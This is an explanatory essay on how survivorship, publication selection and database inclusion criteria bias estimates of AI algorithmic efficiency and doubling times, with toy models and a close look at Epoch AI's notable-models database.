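# Survivorship and publication selection in estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency

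## What efficiency estimates measure and which models they miss

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation an AI method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure training compute, the computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Since the early 2010s, developers have used more and more training compute, but they have also found better network designs, training procedures and data, so reaching the same performance now takes much less compute. How fast this requirement falls matters for forecasts of AI progress and for rules based on training compute.

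Analysts use lists of past models to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. These lists mostly contain models that worked, were published and remembered. If the missing models differ from the listed ones, the estimate can be too high or too low.

### From compute savings to doubling times

Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes 100 units of training compute one year and 33 units the next. Algorithms have then improved by a factor of about 3 in a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which algorithms have improved since a reference year. If the first year is the reference, a developer who uses 100 units in the second year has about 300 units of effective compute, because the run does as well as a 300-unit run would have done with the older methods.

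The doubling time is the time in which algorithmic progress alone doubles effective compute, that is, halves the compute needed for fixed performance. A shorter doubling time means faster progress. If algorithms improve by a constant factor each year, the conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 / log2(yearly factor).

For a factor of 3, log2 is about 1.58 and the doubling time about 7.6 months.

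| Gain per year | Doubling time (months) | Compute needed after one year, from 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.0 | 50 |
| 3 times | 7.6 | 33 |
| 6 times | 4.6 | 17 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 10 |
| 20 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| 60 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |

When algorithmic efficiency improves quickly, small differences in doubling time correspond to large differences in compute. Raising the rate of improvement from 20-fold to 60-fold a year shortens the doubling time by less than a month, but it increases the total gain over three years from 8,000-fold to 216,000-fold.

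Researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this procedure to the Solow residual, which economists use to estimate productivity. The remainder also includes gains from sources other than algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) caution that their figure covers both better training data and better algorithms, and that their method cannot separate the two. Distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one, also affects the estimates. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation appears as a large efficiency gain even though somebody had to train the large model first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends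 in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute.

Some improvements also save different proportions of compute at different scales, which a single yearly factor cannot represent. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The measured gain from the change in design therefore depends on the size of training run the analyst considers.

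### The spread of published estimates

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts published estimates at 3 to 60 times a year, or doubling times from about seven and a half months down to two. Epoch AI's 2026 literature survey found central values from 3 to 20, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It is a weighted mean of the rates at different capability levels. The median of those rates is 16, so the top of the published range depends on how one averages a single set of results.

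| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a fixed accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), main method | Compute for a fixed position on a combined benchmark scale | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| The same, least-squares variant | As above | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| The same, direct comparison of models | As above | 10 | 2 to 400 |
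| MIRI | Least compute that reaches a fixed benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall expectation of 20 |

Most of these ranges come from Epoch AI. Some are 95% confidence intervals, while MIRI's is its author's 80% interval for the coming year. The ranges are also sensitive to the data. Ho and colleagues originally reported a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (1.8 to 6.3 times a year). The much wider interval in the table comes from a later calculation on updated data. The survey's author, who had worked on some of the estimates, called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

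Part of the spread comes from which training phases the estimates cover, rather than which models they sample. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes gains from post-training, the later phase that turns the raw model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that no existing estimate fully captures those gains.

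*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares four rates of efficiency improvement. The cost of running a finished model at a fixed score fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The compute needed for training halved every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image classifiers. The lowest rate, about 1.1 times a year, includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. Much of the gap between these rates comes from differences in what they measure.

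Agreement between estimates can mislead in the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three figures that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Only the 8-month figure concerns measured pre-training compute. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the 7½-month figure is based on the prices of running open models. Because the figures have such different bases, their closeness does little to confirm any of them.

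Efficiency estimates also depend on the level of performance chosen as the target, as Epoch AI argued in objecting to Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. That study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a little more compute and algorithms seem to have contributed little, but if it is hard, early models might need almost unlimited compute and algorithms seem to have contributed nearly everything.

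### Where a training run can drop out

Most training runs produce nothing that an analyst could list. For *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) obtained the internal logs of Kyutai, the lab that built the speech model Moshi. They counted 3,534 training runs behind the newer parts of Moshi. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and design and tuning, including directions the lab later discarded, took 71%.

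The pattern extends beyond Kyutai. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 82.2% of the processor hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues cite a range of 10–23% for the three.

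These shares overstate the number of missing competitors. Many of the runs were small trials, or tests that remove one component to see what it contributes, and nobody would have entered them in a comparison of models. In Kyutai's logs, 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. But some of the other runs were real attempts that performed badly. Statisticians call this survivorship, where the sample lacks models that failed or were abandoned or forgotten. The methods that survive this stage looked promising in early trials and had settings tuned to suit them. More attempts may also be lost for new ideas than for familiar ones. All the work on Moshi's main model, a novel design, took about 40 times as much compute as its final training, against 6.5 times for the more conventional language model inside it.

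A developer may keep a finished model private. Good results are more likely than poor ones to be published, fully disclosed and collected, a tendency known as publication selection. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, since a company may keep an unusually efficient method to itself. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened. When Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, it estimated final training runs only for models that OpenAI had published or released, so spending on a model that OpenAI completed and shelved would be counted in the remainder, along with experiments.

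Selection also affects which results are published for a single model. Researchers who train several versions, or score one version in several ways, may report only the best result (best-run selection). Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might have gradually adopted more favourable evaluation methods, but they think the measured improvements are too large for that to explain.

Epoch AI explains that to use a model, an analyst needs its release date, an estimate of its training compute, and a measure of its capabilities that other models share. Many papers lack at least one of these. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models but could use only about 231, because the others lacked a comparable score, a parameter count, or the size of the training data. The remaining models tend to come from developers who disclose such details and who used a test that stayed popular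 for years. Newer benchmarks are of limited help because models soon score near the maximum, and their scores then no longer show which is more capable.

Somebody must also know that a model exists and add it to the dataset. Ho and colleagues drew on around 200 papers and ran 25 further evaluations, which let them include some models that lacked suitable scores. They describe their sample as models that have historically been close to the state of the art. People compiling such a dataset can easily find well-known systems and strong results, but they may never come across a mediocre model in a little-read paper.

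Finally, analysts exclude some of the reported models, depending on the question they want to answer. Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from any paper so that near-identical models would not be counted as independent evidence, which removed about 50 more. Other analysts try to leave out distilled models. MIRI fitted its lines only to models that had used the least compute of any so far to reach a given capability level. Because these exclusions are recorded, a critic can reverse them and fit the data again, which is impossible for runs that nobody reported.

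A filter that favours good models equally in every year can leave the rate of improvement, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged.

### The best model and the typical model

Even a complete list of models would not give one correct rate. Suppose three developers each train a model to the same score. In one year they need 100, 200 and 400 units of compute, and a year later they need 33, 100 and 300. The lowest requirement fell by a factor of 3, which means efficiency doubled every 7.6 months. The average requirement (the geometric mean, which suits quantities that change by multiplication) fell from 200 units to about 100, which gives a doubling time of a year. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how fast the best model improves and the second measures how fast the typical model of a given date does.

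The "best" models can be those on the capability frontier, which were the most capable at their release, or those on the efficiency frontier, which got the most performance from their compute, whatever their size. A company with mediocre algorithms can reach the capability frontier if its budget is enormous. A small, cheap model can be on the efficiency frontier even if the leading systems outperform it at everything.

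A curve fitted through all the models in a sample describes the typical model. Such fits often assume that all labs are equally good at a given date. Epoch AI's survey calls this assumption "clearly false", though its author had made it in one of his own papers. Models of the same date and size differ in how well they use their compute. A model's latent quality is the part of its algorithmic efficiency that its date and recorded features do not explain. Selection operates largely through this quality.

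Governments that want to restrict AI by limiting training compute need to know how fast the efficiency frontier is advancing, because it takes only one skilled developer to train a dangerous model with less compute, even if everyone else remains inefficient. Barnett considers an agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and monitors large clusters of chips. If a run below the threshold could produce a dangerous model, governments must lower the threshold, and at some point a small unmonitored cluster would be enough to train one.

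Forecasters of AI-driven research need efficiency estimates that cover the leading developers. Tadepalli models a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI with no growth in chips or human staff. This acceleration occurs in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of rates of efficiency improvement and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Efficiency in his model mainly means the efficiency of running AI systems, so a rate for training is only a rough substitute.

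The typical model matters more for estimating what an ordinary developer will have to spend, or how much of the field's past progress came from better methods. On the second question, Ho and colleagues estimated that 60–95% of the performance gains came from scaling and 5–40% from algorithms.

Missing models affect the two kinds of estimate differently. An abandoned run that performed badly is unlikely to have set an efficiency record, so leaving it out has little effect on an estimate for the best model. One very efficient model that a company keeps secret could change that estimate a great deal. For an estimate of the typical model, failed and forgotten attempts count as much as famous ones if the question covers everything developers tried, not only what they released.

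## When selection changes the growth rate and when it changes only the level

Selection biases the typical model's estimated rate of improvement only if the selection becomes stricter or looser over time. A toy model with hypothetical figures shows why.

Suppose that a model released in year t has

log2(efficiency) = g × t + e.

Here g is the number of times the field's efficiency doubles each year, and e is the model's latent quality, also in doublings. A model with e = 1 needs half as much compute as the average model of its date to reach the same performance, and a model with e = −1 needs twice as much. Among all the models developers train in a year, e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. This example uses g = 1 and s = 1, so the typical model's efficiency doubles every 12 months, and about two-thirds of models are within a factor of two of the average.

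### Constant and changing filters

Suppose a dataset contains only the better half of each year's models. Statisticians call this truncation, meaning that the models below a cut-off are missing and the analyst does not know how many there were. The average e in the better half is 0.80, so these models are about 1.7 times as efficient as the average for their year. Because this advantage is the same every year, it cancels out when the analyst compares years, and the measured doubling time is still 12 months.

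Now suppose that the dataset keeps the best 50% in the first year but only the best 10% five years later. The average e rises from 0.80 to 1.76. Real efficiency has doubled 5 times, but the dataset shows 5.96 doublings, and the doubling time reads as about 10 months. If the filter instead loosens from the best 10% to the best 50%, the dataset shows only 4.04 doublings and the doubling time reads as about 15 months. In general,

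measured doublings per year = g + s × (change in m) / T,

where m is the average latent quality of the included models, in units of s, and T is the number of years. The same tightening matters less in a longer dataset. Over ten years, it would shorten the doubling time only to 10.9 months.

Selection can become stricter without anyone deciding to change it. If the staff of a database only have time to add ten models a year, and the field grows from 20 models a year to 100, the share they include falls from half to a tenth. If they look for the best models, this produces roughly the 10-month error above. A database that covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones has an error in the opposite direction.

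A fixed standard can also become less selective. Suppose the dataset accepts any model at least as efficient as the average model of the first year. It accepts half of the first year's models, but five years later almost every model passes, so the average e of the included models is close to zero. The measured doubling time is then about 14 months.

Even a filter that always keeps the best half leaves the growth rate unchanged only if the spread of latent quality, s, stays constant. If s grew from 1 to 2 over the five years, the average e of the better half would rise from 0.80 to 1.60, and the estimated doubling time would be about 10 months.

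### The best model in a growing field

An analyst who follows each year's best model faces a different problem, because the best of many models is usually better than the best of a few. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected gap between the largest and smallest of n draws from a normal distribution. Because the distribution is symmetrical, the expected largest value is half that gap above the mean, which is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100.

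If the number of models released each year grows from 10 to 100 over five years, the efficiency of each year's best model doubles 5.97 times, compared with 5 times for the field as a whole. The best model's efficiency therefore doubles about every 10 months and the typical model's every 12, even if the dataset is complete.

The extra gain shrinks as the field grows. According to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values, the expected maximum is close to

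s × (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

For 1,000 draws this gives about 3.24 s, so a second tenfold increase in the number of models adds 0.73 doublings, compared with 0.97 for the first, and a third adds about 0.6. Anyone who extrapolates the progress of the yearly best assumes that the number of serious attempts will keep multiplying, and at an increasing pace.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with thousands of open language models. The number of models at each level of compute was uneven and changed over time. They chose not to fit a curve through the top scores, partly because, they argue, it would mix real changes in performance with changes in how many models people trained, how hard they searched for good settings and how many weak runs they discarded.

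### Records that rise without progress

Some analysts track the running record, the best result so far. It can never fall, so it tends to rise even when nothing improves. If there is no progress in the toy model (g = 0) and developers release 10 models a year, the expected record is 1.54 s after the first year and 2.25 s after the fifth, when there have been 50 models. With s = 1, the best known model is then about 1.6 times as efficient as the best one four years earlier, and an analyst would measure a doubling time of five to six years.

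Such records become rarer over time. Joachim Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains that if nothing improves, the latest of n draws is as likely as any other to be the best, so the chance that it sets a record is 1/n. The same argument applies to whole years. If 10 models are released every year, the second year has a one-in-two chance of beating the record and the fifth year has a one-in-five chance.

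However, a growing field also produces frequent records, so they don't prove progress. Krug describes Yang's attempt to explain the frequency of Olympic records by growth in the number of potential athletes. If the number of entrants grows by a factor of *a* each time, the chance of a record settles at (*a* − 1)/*a*. Yang estimated that *a* was about 1.08 from one Games to the next, which gives a chance of about 7%, too low to explain the records. But a field that grows from 10 models a year to 100 in five years has an *a* of about 1.58, and would eventually set a record in more than a third of years even with no progress.

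After Yang's result, Ballerini and Resnick studied a model of steady improvement that uses the same equation as the toy model above. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) notes that they designed it for sports records in improving populations. In their model, too, the chance of a record settles at a constant level. The order of the records might help tell the explanations apart. *On the records* (2017) compares steady improvement with a widening spread of performances, which could reflect a growing number of participants. Under steady improvement, one broken record makes another more likely. But an AI benchmark usually has too few records for a convincing test.

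When the field is improving quickly, the running record distorts the trend much less, because old models soon stop being competitive. With g = 1, s = 1 and 10 models a year, including older models raises the expected record by only about 0.05 doublings in total. With s = 2, it adds about a third of a doubling, mostly in the first few years, and a five-year dataset would show a doubling time of about 11 months.

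### How much latent quality varies

All these errors grow in proportion to s, and real models seem to vary more than the toy ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After accounting for training compute, release period and developer, they found that among models from ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If latent quality is normally distributed, that corresponds to an s of about 2.1 doublings.

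This figure is only a rough guide to s. Published models are already a selected group, and removing the weakest models narrows the spread. Mertens and colleagues also subtracted each developer's average advantage, which would count as latent quality in a study that does not record the developer. On the other hand, errors in the data widen the spread. With an s of 2.1, the effects of selection on a true doubling time of 12 months are large:

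| What the analyst follows, first year → five years later | Expected e, in units of s | Measured doubling time if s = 1 (months) | If s = 2.1 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models, 10 → 100 models | 0 → 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Average of the best 50% in both years | 0.80 → 0.80 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Average of the best 50% → best 10% | 0.80 → 1.76 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Average of the best 10% → best 50% | 1.76 → 0.80 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
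| Single best model, out of 10 → out of 100 | 1.54 → 2.51 | 10.1 | 8.5 |

An analyst cannot usually spot a change in selection by looking at the trend. Mertens and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress shared across developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. Their coefficients imply that the factor had already reached about 7.8 in the middle period, so all of the measured improvement came between the first and second periods. Real progress may have surged and then stopped, but the same pattern would appear if the models that entered the sample after the first period were a stronger selection than the earlier ones.

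### Real quality or luck

So far e has been a single number, but it can combine several effects. A model may be unusually efficient because its developer prepared better data or chose better settings. It may also look efficient because a training run happened to go well, because test questions leaked into the training data, or because someone underestimated its compute.

Whether e is real or just luck and measurement error matters a great deal for the best model but not for the typical one, where a filter that tightens over time biases the estimate either way. If e is entirely real, the best of 100 models really is better than the best of 10, and the toy model's 10-month doubling time (with s = 1) correctly measures how fast the best model improves. If e is entirely luck and measurement error, the winner would fall back to the average on a fresh test with correct compute figures, and the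 true doubling time is 12 months. If half of the variance is real, the winner keeps half of its apparent lead on average, and the true doubling time for winners is about 11 months.

Extreme results deserve the most suspicion, because a model is more likely to get one when errors are in its favour. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a public leaderboard of models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. One model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.48 on hard mathematics problems. The runners-up scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that several groups usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, whereas an isolated high score can come from overfitting to the test or leaked questions.

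An extreme value can depend strongly on who is in the sample. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score. Over the period they studied, it fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, but by a factor of nearly 8,000 when they included smaller developers. Some small developers may have been remarkably efficient, but the larger drop could also come from a single model whose training compute was recorded as far too low.

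Some of the variation is specific to the task rather than the result of luck or general quality. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics benchmark, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. A model built this way is efficient at mathematics, but that is weak evidence of how much compute the same developer would need for other tasks.

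Repeated measurements are the best way to distinguish a model's real advantage from luck. If a second training run and a new test give the same result, the advantage is probably real. Few datasets of past models include such repetitions, and a paper that reports only the best of several runs leaves out the results needed to judge how much luck was involved.

### Choosing models by compute or by performance

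Analysts often restrict a dataset to large models or to high-scoring models. Restricting by compute harms a regression much less than restricting by score.

Suppose that performance depends on compute, date and latent quality. If performance is also measured in doublings of effective compute, then

performance = c + g × t + e,

where c is the number of doublings of compute above some reference amount. An analyst who keeps only models above a certain level of compute has selected on an input. Among the remaining models, e still averages zero at every date and every level of compute, so the regression gives the right coefficients, although with less precision because there are fewer models and a narrower range. This works only if developers with better algorithms do not systematically use more compute than others, or less.

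Selecting by performance is different, because a model with little compute can reach the required score only if its latent quality is high. Let g = 1 and s = 1 again, and suppose the dataset includes only models with a performance of at least 0. In the first year, models with half the reference compute (c = −1) need an e of at least 1 to qualify, and the ones that qualify have an average e of 1.53. Models with twice the reference compute (c = 1) qualify with any e above −1, and their average e is only 0.29. The difference in compute should raise performance by 2 doublings, but in the sample it appears to raise it by 0.76.

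The same thing happens to progress over time, because older models also need exceptional quality to reach the bar. The table shows the averages when the bar stays at 0 and when it rises to 1 after two years.

| Compute and date | Average performance of all models | Average in the sample, bar stays at 0 | Average in the sample, bar rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference, first year | −1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
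| Twice the reference, first year | 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Half the reference, two years later | 1 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Twice the reference, two years later | 3 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

With a fixed bar, two years of progress and a fourfold increase in compute both appear to be worth about 1.24 doublings on average, instead of 2. An analyst who looked only at the gain over time would underestimate progress. But most estimates of algorithmic efficiency divide the gain from a year of progress by the gain from a doubling of compute. Both gains are too small by the same factor, so the errors cancel and the estimated doubling time is still 12 months.

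When the bar for publication rises over time, the errors no longer cancel. Two years of progress appear to be worth 1.52 doublings, and a fourfold increase in compute only 1.01. The ratio implies about 1.5 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 8 months. A rising bar is probably closer to how publication works, since researchers usually have to compare a new model with recent competitors.

### Fitting a frontier

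Ordinary regression describes the typical model, so researchers studying the best models need a different method. Each alternative makes its own assumptions about how the best models differ from the others.

Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of the data should lie below. It does this by weighting errors above the curve differently from errors below it (Koenker and Hallock, 2001, *Quantile Regression*). For the 98th percentile, which Zhang and colleagues used, a model above the curve counts 49 times as much as a model the same distance below it. The fit therefore stays near the top of the data, but a single extreme result has little influence on it.

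In the toy model, the 98th percentile of e is 2.05 s whether there are 10 models a year or 100, so growth in the field does not distort the rate. But 10 models are too few to locate the 98th percentile, so the analyst has to rely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Quantile regression also only partly corrects for a changing filter. If the dataset goes from the best 50% of models to the best 10%, the 98th percentile of the included models rises from 2.33 s to 2.88 s. With s = 1, the estimated doubling time is 10.8 months, which is more accurate than the 10.1 months from the averages but still too short. Adding many mediocre models would also lower the 98th percentile, even if the best models were as good as before.

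Zhang and colleagues fitted such curves to scores on six benchmarks as a function of pre-training compute, and checked whether the curve from one period still held in the next, up to March 2025. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But on hard mathematics, the top scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. Part of the stability on those four benchmarks is unsurprising, because developers kept using the same base models. Models derived from Llama 3 8B alone accounted for more than 100 entries in each of the four periods.

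They also evaluated about 2,400 open models that were missing from the leaderboard, including new model families released up to March 2026. Except in mathematics, the old curves still lay above the best results in this group. Apparently, few exceptional models were missing from the leaderboard. But the check covered only released models, so it provides no evidence about models that companies kept private or abandoned. Zhang and colleagues caution that strong selection in what gets reported could shift their curves.

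Stochastic frontier analysis is an older approach from economics. Meintanis and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for stochastic frontier models based on the characteristic function*, trace it to two papers from 1977, which used it to study production. Applied to AI models, the equation would be

log2(efficiency) = frontier(t) + v − u.

The term v is random noise, which can help or hurt, and u is inefficiency, which is never negative because nobody can do better than the frontier except by luck. The model is meant to separate real quality from luck, but to do so the analyst has to assume a distribution for each term. Analysts usually assume that v is normal and that u has many small values and a tail of large ones. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) warns that the estimated inefficiencies can vary with these assumptions. Acerenza and Rosas (2026),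 in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, propose a way to calculate how far the assumptions can be relaxed before a conclusion about efficiency no longer holds.

Survivorship is a problem for this method, which infers inefficiency from the long tail of poor performers. If those models never enter the dataset, the tail disappears. In the toy model, cutting off the lower half leaves a tail on the opposite side. A standard analysis could then estimate almost no inefficiency and place the frontier close to the average of the survivors.

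Data envelopment analysis avoids assumptions about distributions by drawing a boundary around the best observations. In its basic form, it treats every observation as exact, so any lucky result pushes the frontier outwards. MIRI's method of fitting lines to the models that set new records for low compute has a similar weakness. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) tested several methods on simulated data with a known frontier. The simulations used 210 observations, a third of them much noisier than the rest, and in one case an eighth were outliers. Data envelopment analysis placed the frontier well above its true position, while standard stochastic frontier analysis placed it too low.

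A frontier that is too high or too low by the same factor every year still gives the right doubling time. The error affects the rate only if it changes over time, for example because the number of models grows or because later compute figures are less reliable. Developers have become more secretive about training compute, so analysts must estimate it for many of the leading recent models. If a method fits the most extreme estimates, this added noise can look like faster progress.

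## The Epoch AI database of notable models

Many studies of AI trends rely on a public database of models that Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's staff mark some of the models as notable, for example because they performed unusually well, became famous or cost a lot to train. According to *Records*, a page of the database's documentation, the database held 3,731 models in 2026, of which 1,128 (30%) were notable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the notable set because they knew of no public dataset that was more comprehensive, but warned that the notability criteria are themselves a selection effect.

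### How models enter the database

Epoch AI found its models through literature reviews, historical accounts, highly cited papers, top conference proceedings, suggestions from individuals, and Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and benchmark results. Staff also check the references in notable papers and follow the news and the leading labs. In early 2024, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI offered to pay people who identified missing models. It now runs an automated search for new releases every week.

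Most of these sources favour models that somebody already considered important. Reviewers write about influential work, and benchmark leaderboards put the best result at the top. The weekly search is broader but covers only new models, so the database probably contains more ordinary models from recent years than from earlier ones. This would make an efficiency estimate based on the whole database understate the rate of progress.

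To enter the database, a model only has to be reliably documented, include a learning component, and have been trained. The full database also contains models that Epoch AI found during its research on algorithmic progress and AI for biology. This makes it broader than the notable set, but it partly reflects what the institute has chosen to study.

### What counts as notable

To be notable, a model has to meet only one of several criteria. These are the current ones, from Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

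| Criterion | Requirement | Selects mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark | Outcome |
| Citations | More than 5,000 | Outcome |
| Use | More than one million users a month | Outcome |
| Historical significance | Importance equivalent to the other criteria | Outcome, often judged in hindsight |
| Training cost | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | Input |
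| Staff discretion | At least as notable as models that meet the other criteria | Varies |

Epoch AI has changed these criteria over time. In early 2024, its database guide set the citation threshold at only 1,000 and had no cost criterion. By October 2024, *Large-Scale AI Models* listed high training cost among the reasons for selecting a model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) still referred to 1,000 citations at the end of May 2025, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from late 2025, gives 5,000 and includes the 1% rule. The FAQ on the public database page still gives 1,000, whereas the documentation, with model counts from June 2026, gives 5,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not record the change. Two studies of "notable models" may therefore have used different samples, even for the same years.

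The state-of-the-art criterion is a bar that rises as models improve, and in the toy model a rising bar made the doubling time look too short. However, the criterion also loosens as researchers create more benchmarks, because a model has more chances to be the best on a recognised one. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, 10 submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

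Citations are a less direct sign of quality. A paper may be cited thousands of times because it introduced a useful method or came with a model that anyone could download. The criterion favours efficient models if citations follow performance, and otherwise mostly adds noise. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach as the number of AI papers grows. The number of users is also an indirect sign of quality, since it depends partly on how many customers a company already has.

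Training cost is an input, so selecting models by cost alone would usually introduce little bias. Combining it with the other criteria causes a problem, because an expensive model qualifies regardless of its performance, while a cheap one has to be excellent, famous or popular.

Suppose that in the toy model every high-compute model qualifies, but a low-compute model qualifies only if its latent quality is at least one standard deviation above average. The low-compute models in the sample then have an average e of 1.53, and the high-compute models an average of zero. If the high-compute models used 16 times as much compute, their performance should be 4 doublings ahead, but in the sample it is only about 2.5 ahead, so each doubling of compute appears to add 0.62 doublings of performance. A year of progress still appears to add a full doubling, because the filter stays the same from year to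 year. Dividing the gain from a year by the gain from a doubling of compute gives about 1.6 doublings of efficiency a year, so the estimated doubling time is 7.4 months instead of 12.

An analyst could avoid this error by comparing different sizes of the same model, which share a training method and differ mainly in compute. But when a developer releases several versions, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute, so the database allows fewer of these comparisons.

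Epoch AI's staff can select for efficiency when they use their discretion to include models. Epoch AI says it may mark a model as notable because no other model offers a better combination of cost and performance on an important task, even if others score higher. Every model chosen this way has high latent quality. Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of a paper that does not qualify. The paper trained small models to study how performance depends on scale and did not attempt record results. Such work can reveal a lot about efficiency, but it rarely meets criteria based on fame, cost or performance.

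### Early fame and recent lag

Epoch AI has not searched systematically for models from before 2010. It took them mainly from textbooks and reviews, and by June 2026 it had only 215, compared with 3,306 from 2010 onward. A mediocre model from 1995 is unlikely to appear in a textbook, but one from 2025 may be added through the weekly search. Coverage of language and vision models is fair for 2010 to 2018 and most thorough after that. The database has 131 language models from the first period and 1,801 from the second.

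Many neural networks that Epoch AI includes for their historical significance performed worse than other methods of their time but influenced later work. An analyst will underestimate progress if the early models in a sample were unusually efficient, and overestimate it if they were influential but inefficient. This matters little for most efficiency estimates, which start in 2012 or later, but hindsight also affects the 2010s, because researchers are more likely to remember a 2013 model if its methods later proved successful.

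For recent models, the main problem is that citations take years to accumulate. A small model from last year usually doesn't qualify as notable until it gains citations or users, whereas a very expensive one qualifies on release. In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI noted that the number of notable models with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021, and attributed most of the fall to gaps in its data. As evidence, it pointed to a copy of the database from a year earlier, in which the number of notable models began to fall even sooner. If development had really slowed, the decline should have started at the same time in both copies. Epoch AI acknowledged that part of the fall might be real.

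This lag makes the notable models of recent years too large on average, which exaggerates the growth of training compute. However, it may cause efficiency progress to be underestimated. Older notable models were mostly included for their performance or influence, while more of the recent ones were included because they were expensive. If the older models average one doubling above their contemporaries in latent quality and those from ten years later average none, a true doubling time of 12 months would be estimated as 13.3 months. The rising bar for state-of-the-art results has the opposite effect, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

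Analysts can reduce the problem by leaving out the latest models. Kumar and Manning fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and excluded 2024 because the data for that year were probably incomplete. A gap of about a year gives staff time to add less prominent models, which can take months, but few papers gather 5,000 citations that quickly.

### Missing compute figures

Only 1,429 models in the full database (38%) have an estimate of training compute, while 64% have a parameter count. Epoch AI publishes these shares for the database as a whole, not by release year or for notable models alone, so they do not show how much disclosure has changed in 2025 and 2026.

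According to Epoch AI's May 2025 report, training compute was known for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, or 63%. (A base model comes from a new training run rather than from modifying an existing model.) Since 2010, the number with known compute had grown by 18% a year and the total number by 12%, which implies that the share with known compute roughly doubled. More recently, the leading developers have tended to publish less about training. Epoch AI had specific estimates for 84 of the 156 notable models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, or 54%. This share is not directly comparable with the 2023 figure because it covers large models from several years.

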